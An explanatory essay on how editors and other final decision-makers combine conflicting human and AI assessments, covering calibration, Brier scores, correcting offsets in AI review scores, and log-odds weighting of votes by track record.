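# How final decision-makers should combine conflicting human and AI assessments

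## What a final decision-maker has to combine

Many decisions now start from both a human and an AI opinion on the same case. A journal editor may have referees' reports and an AI review, a hospital may have a radiologist's and a program's readings of the same scan, and forecasting groups collect estimates from people and language models. Each of these judgments, human or machine, is an assessment. The final decision-maker is the person or body that has to turn the assessments into one decision, which is difficult when they conflict.

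Human and AI assessments often conflict. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI judgments across ten datasets, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfake videos. People working without AI help disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases, ranging from 22% for classifying book reviews to 49% for detecting deceptive hotel reviews.

Three older lines of research bear on this problem. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. This jury theorem has some force even in small groups. Three independent voters who are each right 75% of the time produce a majority that is right 84% of the time. But if each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters drives the majority's accuracy towards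 zero, as Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025) note in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*. Research on forecast combination began in earnest in 1969, when John Bates and Clive Granger combined two sets of airline passenger forecasts and got smaller errors than either set had alone. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas and found the formulas as good or better in nearly every study. Meehl mainly asked which of the two to trust, and combining them raises further questions.

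### A paper, two referees and an AI reviewer

Suppose an editor must predict whether a paper's main result will replicate, meaning that a new study of the same question with new data will find the same thing. Two human referees are each right about this 75% of the time, and an AI reviewer is right 85% of the time. For this paper, both referees predict that the result won't replicate, and the AI reviewer predicts that it will. For simplicity, assume that half of all papers replicate and that each assessor is equally accurate on the papers that do and the papers that don't.

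Another team later repeats the study, and the new result, called the answer key, shows which assessment was right. An assessor's track record is the percentage of their past assessments that matched the answer key. A referee who judged 30 of 40 checked papers correctly has a track record of 75%, and an AI reviewer that judged 34 of 40 correctly has one of 85%.

Some of these numbers are close to real results. SCORE, a large US-funded programme on the credibility of social science, repeated studies from 164 papers and replicated 49% of them (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). Two methods of pooling human predictions were right 76% and 78% of the time. Because those figures are for groups, 75% is somewhat generous for a single referee. The AI reviewer's 85% is an assumption, and none of the three automated methods in SCORE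 predicted replication consistently.

An editor who judges human and AI assessors by replication results has to choose what counts as a successful replication, and that choice affects every assessor's track record. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, counted individual claims as well as papers, and found that 55% of the claims replicated (151 of 274). When they applied thirteen criteria for a successful replication, the rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%.

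### Combining and advising

The editor is combining assessments when he or she merges what three assessors, working separately, send in. In advising, which is more common, the AI gives its view and a human who has seen it decides. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adds delegation, in which a routing rule sends each case to either the human or the machine. Online platforms delegate when software removes the obvious violations and passes the doubtful posts to people.

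If a referee reads the AI review before writing a report and then agrees with it, the editor cannot tell whether the referee reached the same view independently or adopted the AI's. The referee's 75% record no longer applies either, because the referee earned it working alone. Hospitals face a similar problem. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced software that flags blood clots in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. The drop could mean that they had learned when to trust the software or that they had simply become more deferential, and the rate of agreement alone cannot distinguish the two.

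Both arrangements usually aim at complementarity, meaning that the human and AI together do better than either alone. If a referee is right 75% of the time and an AI reviewer 85%, a combination that is right 88% of the time is complementary. A combination that is right 80% of the time improves on the referee, but the editor would do better to use the AI alone. Complementarity is hard to reach. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, cite a meta-analysis in which human-AI combinations often did worse than the better partner. Complementarity also can't be observed case by case. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that it is a judgment about past decisions, so assessing it requires knowing the correct answers.

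### Votes, scores and probabilities

A vote names one of the options, here "will replicate" or "will not replicate". It doesn't record how confident the assessor is, so a referee who is 51% sure casts the same vote as one who is 99% sure.

A score places the case on a scale, such as 6 out of 10. It keeps the degree but has no fixed unit. One assessor's 6 may be another's 8, and the editor can't tell from either number how often papers with that score replicate. This can be true even of scores that look like probabilities. The Center for Open Science ran a public competition in which automated systems gave research claims a confidence score between 0 and 1. In the first round, about half the claims replicated regardless of score, according to the center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*.

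A probability has a fixed meaning if the assessor is calibrated, which means that events given probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. Of all the claims a calibrated assessor puts at 0.2, for example, 20% replicate. *Are All Experts Equally Good?* (2018), a study of analysts' earnings estimates, gives the example of a poorly calibrated forecaster who assigns a probability of 70% to events that happen 60% of the time. Even a calibrated probability leaves out the evidence behind it. Two assessors who both say 0.7 may have relied on the same table in the paper or on separate facts, and the editor should treat these cases differently.

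Decision-makers often collect probabilities from the AI but only votes from the humans, which loses more information than it seems to. Nalisnick and colleagues model a human vote as a single draw from an underlying probability, so a referee who privately puts the probability of "yes" at 70% votes "yes" on seven such papers in ten. An editor could estimate the 70% from many draws, but gets only one. They prove that, under their assumptions, a formula that merges the two assessments can preserve the AI's calibration but not the human's.

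Calibration is also different from accuracy. If half of all papers replicate, an assessor who gives every paper a 0.5 chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify which ones will replicate. Conversely, Scale Labs found that AI models predicted the results of scientific experiments about as accurately as human experts, but the models' confidence was a much worse guide to whether they were right. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they thought impossible to answer without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they thought feasible.

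The Brier score is the usual measure that reflects both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the result replicates and 0.64 if it fails, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

The Brier score, where lower is better, can measure how much information is lost when a reviewer gives a vote instead of a probability. A referee who is right 75% of the time, and whose votes the editor reads as certainties, scores 0 on three papers in four and 1 on the fourth. The average is 0.25, the same as for someone who knows nothing and always says 0.5. If the referee says 0.75 or 0.25 instead, the average falls to 0.1875. For the AI reviewer, the corresponding figures are 0.15 and 0.1275.

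By this measure, automated prediction of replication has had mixed results. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, no team beat 0.25 in the competition's first round, all fifteen did in the second, and eight of fifteen did in the third, which used only 41 claims. The 0.25 benchmark suits only sets of questions in which the event happens about half the time. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained language models to forecast news events and reached a Brier score of 0.165. In their test set 28.5% of the events happened, so a forecaster who said 0.285 every time would have scored 0.204. Brier scores are therefore safe to compare only between forecasts of the same cases.

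Combining assessments also requires log odds. The log odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which is 0 at p = 0.5, about 1.10 at 0.75, about 1.73 at 0.85, and −1.10 at 0.25. Under Bayes' rule, independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so their logarithms add. If the odds start even and one piece of evidence favours replication by 3 to 1, the probability becomes 0.75. A second, independent piece of the same strength makes the odds 9 to 1 and the probability 0.90. In log odds, this is 1.10 + 1.10 = 2.20. Log odds also give the best weights for independent votes.

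### Four reasons for a disagreement

Frequent disagreement is normal even among good assessors. If a referee errs on 25% of papers and the AI reviewer independently errs on 15%, they disagree on 32.5% of papers, the share on which exactly one of them errs (0.25 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.75). With the second referee added, all three agree on slightly fewer than half of all papers. Larger panels split more often. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that among 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two advisers are on each side in about 61%.

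So the editor learns little from the disagreement alone. Its source matters more. The four main possibilities are that the assessors differ in their scales, their reliability, their information, or their view of how serious different errors are. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates the first three with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster with no further information should say 0.25.

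A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 0.36. This error is bias, and it pushes the forecasts in the same direction every round. If an AI reviewer scores every paper two points higher than the referees do, the editor may see a disagreement about one paper that is really a difference of scale. Estimating the offset and removing it is comparatively easy, because a systematic error is obvious once there are enough cases. But the bias can return. In the third round of the replication competition, 46% of claims replicated, against 52% and 55% in the rounds the teams had been able to learn from, and the Center for Open Science suspects that the drop left the teams' predictions too high.

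Another forecaster mistakes an unrelated toss for the first of the two, and says 0.5 or 0 depending on how it lands. These forecasts average 0.25, so there is no offset to correct, but they vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome. This variation is noise, and it makes an assessor less reliable. The editor can average it out or give the noisier assessor less weight. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) found that simple averaging of forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. The editor needs forecasts on many events to tell noise from bias, and has almost no way to do so from a single paper.

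Assessors with different information can disagree even when neither has made a mistake. Suppose two forecasters estimate the probability that two fair coin tosses both come up heads. One sees only the first toss, which is heads, and says 0.5. The other sees only the second, which is tails, and says 0. The right combined answer is 0, not the average of 0.25. Had both tosses come up heads, each forecaster would have said 0.5, and the right combined answer would have been 1. The editor's assessors may also have different information. A referee may know that a certain laboratory method is unreliable, while the AI reviewer draws on patterns across thousands of papers.

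Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, built a betting market on this idea. Their trading programs used 41 measured features of each paper and had trained on 402 earlier replications, while the human traders could read the paper itself. Markets with both kinds of trader generally matched or beat markets of programs alone, with exceptions in marketing and education, but the comparison is rough because there were only five papers per field. The possible gain depends on how much information the human and the AI share. In the model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the more they share, the narrower the range of AI ability at which the pair can beat both the human alone and the AI alone. The remedy here is to work out how much of the evidence is separate and to pool that evidence instead of averaging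 it.

The fourth source lies outside the coin game because it concerns what to do with a probability. Suppose the referees and the AI reviewer all put the chance of replication at 0.7. The AI reviewer treats both kinds of error as equally bad, so it votes "will replicate" whenever the probability is above 0.5. The referees think that trusting a false result is three times as bad as doubting a true one. The cutoff that minimizes their expected loss is 3/(3+1), or 0.75, so they vote "will not" even though they agree with the AI reviewer on the probability. No weighting of the votes can fix this, so the editor has to decide how bad each kind of error is, ask for probabilities, and apply one cutoff to the combined figure.

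Sometimes assessors disagree about the standard itself, and a shared cutoff won't resolve that. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) describes psychiatrists who could not reliably agree on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate. It attributes the disagreement to different clinical philosophies, which can't be reconciled by combining scores mathematically.

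With enough cases, a decision-maker can check whether a conflict is more than random error. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) applies this check to ten experts who each judged the same 200 pairs of band structures, which are charts of the energies electrons can have in a material. A computed score ranked the same pairs. If each expert had followed the score apart from random slips, any two experts would have disagreed at the rate given by the formula used above for the referee and the AI reviewer. For 44 of the 45 pairs of experts, the actual rate was lower. The experts were departing from the score on the same comparisons, using some criterion that they could apply but not write down. The test rules out independent slips around the score, but it does not show whether the experts or the score had the better criterion.

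The order in which the editor applies the remedies matters too. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) separates removing bias from the forecasts from the later step of combining the corrected forecasts. An editor who skips the first step may mark down the AI reviewer for using a different scale, and any weight based on that record will repeat the mistake in every later decision. The editor should therefore correct for offsets first, then set weights, then allow for what the assessors share, and finally consider the consequences of error when turning the combined probability into a decision.

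## Correcting systematic offsets between human and AI scores

An offset is the average difference between two assessors' scores for the same cases. If an AI reviewer gives a set of papers 6.8 on average and the referees give them 4.3, the AI reviewer's offset relative to the referees is +2.5. Two assessors can also differ in spread (how much their scores vary from paper to paper) and in validity (how closely their scores follow what the editor wants to know). An editor can remove an offset by subtraction and a difference in spread by rescaling, but neither operation corrects low validity.

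In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) found all three differences in one small sample. They had AI models review 50 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its referees' scores. The referees gave 4.3 out of 10 on average, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave 6.8 and Meta's Llama 4 gave 7.9. Both models' scores also varied less than the referees' did. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.62 with the average human score for each paper (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), while Llama's correlated at −0.01. An editor who subtracted 2.5 points from GPT-5's scores could still learn something from them. Subtracting 3.6 points from Llama's scores would correct their average, but they would still have no relation to the referees' opinions.

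When AI scores vary little, the measured offset also depends on which papers the editor checks. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two AI models gave every group of manuscripts an average of 7.0 to 7.2, while the human averages ranged from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear accepts. An editor would find an offset of at most 0.4 by checking only the clear accepts, but at least 3.6 by checking only the clear rejections. The papers used to measure the offset should therefore resemble those whose scores need correcting.

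### Each model and prompt has its own offset

In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (August 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues show how much the prompt matters. They had five AI models rate 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, 20 from each of six bands of human score. Their standard prompt followed an ordinary conference rubric. Their strict prompt also demanded concrete evidence for high ratings and told the models not to reward presentation unless it affected the science. The rank correlations in the table measure how similarly the AI and the humans ordered the papers.

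| Model | AI minus human, standard prompt | AI minus human, strict prompt | Rank correlation, standard | Rank correlation, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | +2.93 | +1.68 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | +2.09 | +0.02 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 mini | +1.51 | −0.52 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.60 | −0.14 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.42 | −0.34 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

All five models scored above the humans under the standard prompt, and three scored below them under the strict one. The strict prompt lowered Qwen's average by 2.1 points but GPT-5.5's by only 0.7, so an editor can't work out one model's new offset from another's. Changing the prompt affected the ordering of the papers much less. Under the strict prompt, Qwen's average almost equalled the human average, but its scores for individual papers still differed from the human ones by 1.3 points on average,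 so a zero offset doesn't guarantee agreement on individual papers.

The offset also varies with the model, the conference and the material the model receives. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B scored papers 1.50 points above the referees at ICLR 2023 and 2.43 above them at NeurIPS 2022, another machine-learning conference. GPT-5.4 scored about half a point below the referees at ICLR. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), Google's Gemini rated rejected papers higher than humans did, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models showed no significant difference. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, one of the two models gave scores 0.5 to 0.9 points higher when it received the figures as well as the text.

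An offset is therefore specific to a combination of model, version and prompt, and the editor has to measure it again when any of them changes. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) makes the same point about AI ratings of conversations, where a new model's scores aren't comparable with human scores or an older model's until someone recalibrates them. The offset can also change without any update if authors learn to write in ways that AI reviewers score highly.

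### From subtraction to regression

The simplest correction subtracts the average gap between AI and human scores from every AI score. It requires a fairly small set of papers that both have scored. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, used 100 cases to reduce an offset of 0.71 points to within 0.08 of zero, although the reference scores came from GPT-4 rather than people. The standard error of the estimated offset is the standard deviation of the gaps on individual papers divided by the square root of the number of papers. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 rate 7,083 ICLR papers and found that the gaps between its scores and the human averages had a standard deviation of 1.157. With gaps of that size, the standard error is about 0.23 points with 25 papers and about 0.12 with 100.

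Subtracting the offset removes only part of the error. The mean squared gap between AI and human scores equals the square of the offset plus the variance of the gaps. Under a basic prompt, DeepSeek's offset was 1.460 and the standard deviation of the gaps was 1.157, so the mean squared gap was 2.13 + 1.34 = 3.47. Subtracting the offset removes the 2.13 and leaves the 1.34.

Qin and colleagues also tried to remove the offset by rewording the prompt. In one version, they told the model to be as selective as an area chair, the senior academic who oversees a group of referees. The offset fell to 0.20, but the variance of the gaps stayed at 1.33, so the editor could have done equally well by keeping the basic prompt and subtracting 1.46. In another version, they gave the model past score patterns and told it to form a rating and then usually lower it by about a point. This cut the offset to 0.05,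 but the rank correlation with the referees fell from 0.38 to 0.32.

Standardising corrects the spread as well. It measures how many standard deviations an AI score lies above or below the AI's average, and places the corrected score equally far from the human average:

A′ = μ_H + (σ_H/σ_A)(A − μ_A)

Here A is the AI score, μ_H and μ_A are the human and AI averages, and σ_H and σ_A are the standard deviations.

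Quantile matching aligns the whole distribution of AI scores with the distribution of human scores. An AI score that is higher than 70% of the AI's scores becomes the score that is higher than 70% of the human scores. Unlike a linear correction, this can correct a scale that is stretched at one end and squeezed at the other. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, tested 17 corrections with four AI models on five sets of rated AI outputs, and a version of quantile matching ranked first overall. But part of their ranking measured how closely the corrected scores reproduced the human distribution, which is what quantile matching is designed to do.

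Standardising and quantile matching both turn an unusually high AI score into an equally unusual human score. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, explain why this leads to poor predictions. They describe an editor who reads the manuscript of a novel and feels that only one in twenty such books has impressed him more. He will probably predict sales in the top 5%. But book sales are hard to predict, so the best forecast lies between the top 5% and the average for such books. The weaker the link between impressions and sales, the closer the forecast should be to the average.

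Regression makes this adjustment by multiplying the AI's deviation from its average by the correlation r:

predicted human score = μ_H + r(σ_H/σ_A)(A − μ_A)

Suppose Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gives a paper 8.0 under the standard prompt used by Li and colleagues. In their sample, its average score was 7.717 and the human average was 4.782. Subtracting the difference of about 2.93 lowers the 8.0 to 5.07. If the correlation r is 0.45 and the human and AI scores have the same spread, the regression instead predicts a human score of 4.91. The paper is 0.283 points above the AI's average, and 45% of that, or 0.13, is added to the human average.

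The two answers are close because 8.0 is a typical score for this model. If the model had given the paper 4.0, subtraction would produce 1.07 and regression 3.11. The two methods would also nearly agree if the AI's scores varied only half as much as the humans', because the regression multiplier would then be 0.45 × 2 = 0.9.

The difference matters a good deal at low correlations. If the human scores have variance σ², the mean squared error is 2(1 − r)σ² for standardised AI scores and (1 − r²)σ² for regression. At r = 0.45 these are 1.10σ² and 0.80σ². An editor who ignored the AI and guessed the human average for every paper would have a mean squared error of σ². A standardised AI score is therefore a worse guess at the human score than the average is at this correlation, and is more accurate only when r is above 0.5. Standardising is still useful when the aim is to give two sets of scores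 the same distribution.

If the editor has an answer key, they use the outcome in place of the human score in the formula. They fit one regression of the outcome on the AI's scores and another on the referees' scores. Both sets of predictions then have the same average as the outcome, so no offset remains between them.

For probabilities, the usual correction works on log odds:

logit(p′) = a + b·logit(p)

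Here logit(p) is the log odds of p. The constant a corrects the offset by shifting the log odds of every forecast by the same amount. The slope b changes how extreme the forecasts are, which is part of extremizing, so this correction sets b to 1. When the editor fits a to past cases, the best value of a makes the average corrected probability equal to the share of those cases in which the event happened.

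In the replication competition, the share of claims that replicated fell from 55% in one round to 46% in a later one. If nothing else had changed, the right value of a would be the difference in log odds, −0.16 − 0.20 = −0.36. This would change a forecast of 0.70 to 0.62 and a forecast of 0.05 to 0.035. Subtracting nine percentage points instead would turn 0.05 into −0.04, which is not a valid probability.

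### Why removing an offset adds no information

Subtracting an offset from a score adds no information about the paper, because anyone who knows the offset can recover the original score. Subasic and colleagues found a median rank correlation with human ratings of 0.494 both before and after correction. A correction that never reverses the order of two scores can't improve the ranking, and in their tests the methods that could reverse the order didn't improve the ranking either.

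The correction matters when the editor combines AI and human scores or compares them with a fixed cutoff. Suppose the final score is the average of two referees and an AI reviewer with an offset of 2.93. If every paper gets an AI review, every average rises by 0.98 and the ranking stays the same. If only half of the papers get one, those papers gain almost a point over the rest, regardless of their quality.

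Applying one correction to all papers can also leave offsets within individual fields. Qin and colleagues adjusted the scores of four AI models to match the average and spread of the human scores across their whole sample. All four models still scored papers on learning theory 0.36 to 0.62 points lower than the humans did, and scored papers on the ethics of AI higher. Nalisnick and colleagues define calibration relative to a grouping of cases, so a model can be calibrated across all papers but not within each field. An editor could estimate a separate offset for each field, but if 100 papers are divided equally among four fields, each estimate has twice the standard error of a single offset estimated from all 100.

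### Whose offset is the error?

A gap between human and AI scores does not show which are wrong. If the AI's scores are too high by x and the humans' by y, comparing them reveals only x − y. A gap of 2.93 points could mean that the AI's scores are 2.93 points too high, that the referees' are 2.93 points too low, or anything in between. Adjusting the AI's scores to match the human average assumes that y is zero.

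*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compares a human's and an AI judge's ratings of 20 pairs of computer programs that software had reconstructed from their compiled form. Each pair contained the raw reconstruction and a version tidied up by a language model. The two judges ordered the versions similarly, but the quality gap between raw and tidied versions was 2.8 times as large in the AI's ratings as in the human's, almost entirely because the judges disagreed about the raw versions. Nobody had validated either judge, so the paper calls the result "a measured divergence rather than a demonstrated judge error".

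Human review scores are themselves an unreliable standard. Qin and colleagues estimated the reliability of the average human score, on a scale where 1 is perfectly repeatable, at 0.72 for papers on reinforcement learning and 0.60 for papers on the ethics of AI. The highest possible correlation with an imperfect measure is the square root of its reliability, so even an AI that judged true quality perfectly would have a correlation with the average human score of only about 0.85 for reinforcement learning and 0.78 for AI ethics. Noise in the human scores therefore explains some of the AI's apparent lack of validity.

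That noise also distorts comparisons within bands of human score. For the papers that humans rated lowest, all four models gave scores 2.4 to 3.2 points higher than the humans did. Some of those papers were in the lowest band because they happened to get harsh referees, and any fair second assessor would score them higher, so the gap does not by itself show that the models are especially lenient towards bad papers.

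An answer key on the same scale as the assessments can show whether the human scores, the AI scores or both are off. Suppose the referees put the chance of replication at 0.40 on average and the AI reviewer puts it at 0.60. If 40% of the papers replicate, the AI's probabilities were too high; if 60% do, the referees' were too low; and if half do, both were off by 0.10. The answer key has to be fairly large to distinguish these cases. If 20 of 40 papers replicate, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 35% to 65% and includes both averages. If 82 of 164 papers replicate, 164 being the number in the SCORE programme, the interval runs from about 42% to 58% and excludes both.

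A review score can't be checked against an outcome on the same scale, and no external fact makes 4.8 the right average for a set of papers. Converting AI scores to the human level is practical because editors are used to human scores and set their cutoffs by them, but this isn't evidence that the human level is correct.

### Keeping the order and discarding the scale

If no one knows what a score means, the editor might keep only each assessor's ranking of the papers. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, studied reviewers whose scales can take any form, as long as better papers get higher scores. One reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 might correspond to another's 0.1 and 0.9, so adding a constant to each reviewer's scores would not reconcile them. Human reviewers also seldom score enough papers for anyone to estimate their scales. John Langford, program chair of the 2012 ICML machine-learning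 conference, tried adjusting for reviewers' scales and "generally found it significantly harmful". An AI reviewer is easier to correct because it can score thousands of papers under one prompt.

Wang and Shah prove that scores contain a little more information than rankings even when the assessors' scales are unknown, although many researchers had concluded that only the rankings are useful in that case. Suppose an AI would give the better of two papers 8 and the worse one 7, while a human would give them 5 and 4. Each assessor reads a different paper, assigned at random, so neither can rank the two. Choosing the paper with the higher score always selects the one the AI read, which is the better paper half the time.

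Their rule instead picks the higher-scored paper with a probability that grows with the gap between the scores. In one version, a gap of g gives a probability of (1 + g/(1 + g))/2. If the AI reads the better paper, the scores are 8 and 4, and the rule picks the better paper 90% of the time. If the AI reads the worse paper, the scores are 7 and 5, and it does so 17% of the time. Overall, the rule is right 53% of the time. It beats a coin toss whatever the scales are, but an editor who knew the AI's offset was 3 would be right every time.

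*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a human ranking with a model's numerical scores, on the grounds that people compare things more reliably than they score them. The method first merges many human comparisons into one ranking, giving more weight to the more consistent people. It then changes the model's scores as little as possible to fit that ranking, by averaging neighbouring scores that are in the wrong order. If humans rank four papers from worst to best and the model gives them 5, 7, 6 and 8, the second and third papers both become 6.5.

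In one test, people compared 30 images by the number of dots in them, and a program counted the dots in damaged copies. Combining the comparisons with the counts reduced the program's mean squared error from 11.8 to about 9.6. In another test, on the reading difficulty of 490 documents, the error was 29.0 for a simulated model, 8.7 for the human consensus and 8.1 for the combination. With one simpler way of merging the comparisons, the human consensus alone had a lower error than the combination (7.8 against 8.1). So the method improved greatly on a poor model but not reliably on the humans. It also needs a reasonable ranking to work from. Its results worsened gradually as the experimenters reversed more of the human comparisons, and collapsed after about 500 reversals.

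Xie and colleagues prove that their method will probably bring the model's scores closer to the truth if the human ranking is accurate enough and the model's errors are independent of the humans'. The method doesn't remove an offset, because averaging out-of-order scores leaves their total unchanged. If the model scores every paper 2.93 points too high, the combined scores will also be 2.93 points too high on average. An offset matters less for counting dots, where the model's scale has a real unit. With review scores, the editor still has to decide whether to use the humans' overall level or the model's.

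## Weighting assessments by track record

After removing the offsets, the editor has to decide how much weight to give each assessor, and the natural guide is their track record. If the assessors' errors are independent and the editor knows exactly how accurate each one is, simple formulas give the best possible weights. In practice the editor can only estimate each assessor's accuracy, and weights based on those estimates often do no better than equal weights.

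### The best weights for votes

Suppose an assessor is right with probability a, both on papers that replicate and on papers that don't. A vote of "will replicate" is then a/(1−a) times as likely for a paper that replicates as for one that doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the vote multiplies the odds of replication by a/(1−a), and a vote of "will not" divides them by the same amount. In log odds, each vote therefore adds or subtracts

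w = ln(a/(1−a))

and the editor should choose the side with the larger total. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that this rule is right more often than any other way of combining independent votes, as Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, explain. An assessor who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, as *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) notes. One who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so the editor should count that vote for the other side.

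In the running example, each referee's "will not" is worth odds of 0.75/0.25 = 3, so together the two votes are worth 3 × 3 = 9. The AI reviewer's "will" is worth 0.85/0.15 = 5.67. The referees' votes outweigh the AI reviewer's by 9 to 5.67, or 2.20 to 1.73 in log odds, so the paper's chance of replicating is about 39%.

The AI reviewer's vote carries as much weight as both referees' votes combined when its odds of being right are 9 to 1, an accuracy of 90%. Above that, its vote should decide the case even when both referees disagree with it. The break-even point rises with the referees' accuracy. It is about 78% if each referee is right 65% of the time, and about 94% if each is right 80% of the time.

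With only three assessors, the weights can differ considerably without changing the decision. An AI reviewer that is right 76% of the time has a weight of 1.15, and one that is right 89% of the time has a weight of 2.09. The editor would make the same decisions with either, because two agreeing referees outweigh either one, and either one can break a tie between the referees. As long as the AI reviewer is right less than 90% of the time, the best rule is a simple majority vote. If it is right 85% of the time, the majority is right on 88.1% of papers.

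With two assessors, combining votes is no more accurate than following the better assessor alone. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) finds that in this case the log-odds rule follows the more accurate voter. An editor with one referee at 75% and an AI reviewer at 85% can do no better than 85%. The referee's vote never changes the verdict, but it does change how confident the editor should be, since the AI reviewer is right 94% of the time when the referee agrees and 65% of the time when the referee doesn't. This helps the editor decide which papers need another look.

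The calculation also assumes that half of all papers replicate. If the share is different, the editor adds its log odds to the total, as if it were one more vote. In the example, the total favors the AI reviewer's assessment once more than about 61% of comparable papers replicate.

A more troublesome assumption is that each assessor is equally accurate on papers that replicate and papers that don't. Suppose the AI reviewer is right on 95% of papers that replicate but only 75% of those that don't. If half of all papers replicate, its overall accuracy is still 85%. But its "will" vote carries odds of only 0.95/0.25 = 3.8, because it also votes that way on a quarter of the papers that don't replicate, while its "will not" vote carries odds of 0.75/0.05 = 15. Two referees with 75% accuracy who both disagree with the AI should outvote it when it predicts success but not when it predicts failure.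 An editor with enough checked papers should therefore keep a separate record for each kind of vote.

### The best weights for numerical estimates

Sometimes the assessors estimate a quantity, such as the size of the effect that a replication will find. Let v₁ be the variance of the AI reviewer's errors and v₂ the variance of the referee's, with any offsets already removed. If the AI's estimate gets weight w and the referee's gets 1−w, and their errors are independent, the error variance of the combination is

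w²v₁ + (1−w)²v₂

If the assessors' errors are independent and average zero, a weighted average of their scores has the smallest expected squared error when each weight is proportional to one over the assessor's error variance. If the AI reviewer is typically off by 0.1 and the referee by 0.2, the variances are 0.01 and 0.04, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted average is typically off by 0.089, slightly less than the AI reviewer alone.

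With equal weights, the typical error would be 0.112, which is larger than the AI reviewer's alone. A plain average of two independent estimates beats the better one only if the worse one's error variance is less than three times as large. But with the right weights, a second independent estimate always helps, however poor it is. This is true of estimates but not of votes, because the AI's figure can move part of the way towards the referee's, while a verdict can only change completely or stay the same.

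Small mistakes in the weights add little error. If the best weight is w* and the editor uses w, the error variance rises by (w − w*)²(v₁ + v₂). With variances of 0.010 and 0.015, the best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and using equal weights raises the error variance by only 4%.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Bates and Granger's work led many researchers to look for better weights, but *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of this research, finds that a simple average often outperforms more complicated schemes. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that the schemes that worked best for them adjusted the weights to past data only slightly or not at all.

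The main explanation is that weights estimated from a track record contain error. The standard error of an accuracy measured on n cases is √(a(1−a)/n). If the AI reviewer was right on 85 of 100 checked papers, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 92%, which corresponds to weights from 1.27 to 2.44. Since the interval includes 90%, 100 cases aren't enough for the editor to determine whether the AI reviewer should outvote two agreeing referees.

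Suppose the true accuracies are 75%, 75% and 85%, and an editor calculates the weights from 100 checked papers for each assessor. About 14% of the time, chance alone will give the AI reviewer more weight than both referees combined. The editor will then follow the AI reviewer and be right on 85% of papers, whereas a majority vote, which requires no records, would be right on 88.1%. Averaged over all possible records, the estimated weights give an accuracy of about 87.7%. With only 40 checked papers for each assessor, the editor would choose the wrong rule about a quarter of the time.

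Equal weights do worse when the assessors differ greatly in accuracy. If the AI reviewer's true accuracy were 95%, a majority vote would be right on 91.9% of papers, while weights estimated from 100 cases would be right on more than 94% on average. This fits Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis's 2009 explanation that a simple average can do better when the best weights are close to equal, because estimating the weights then adds error for little gain.

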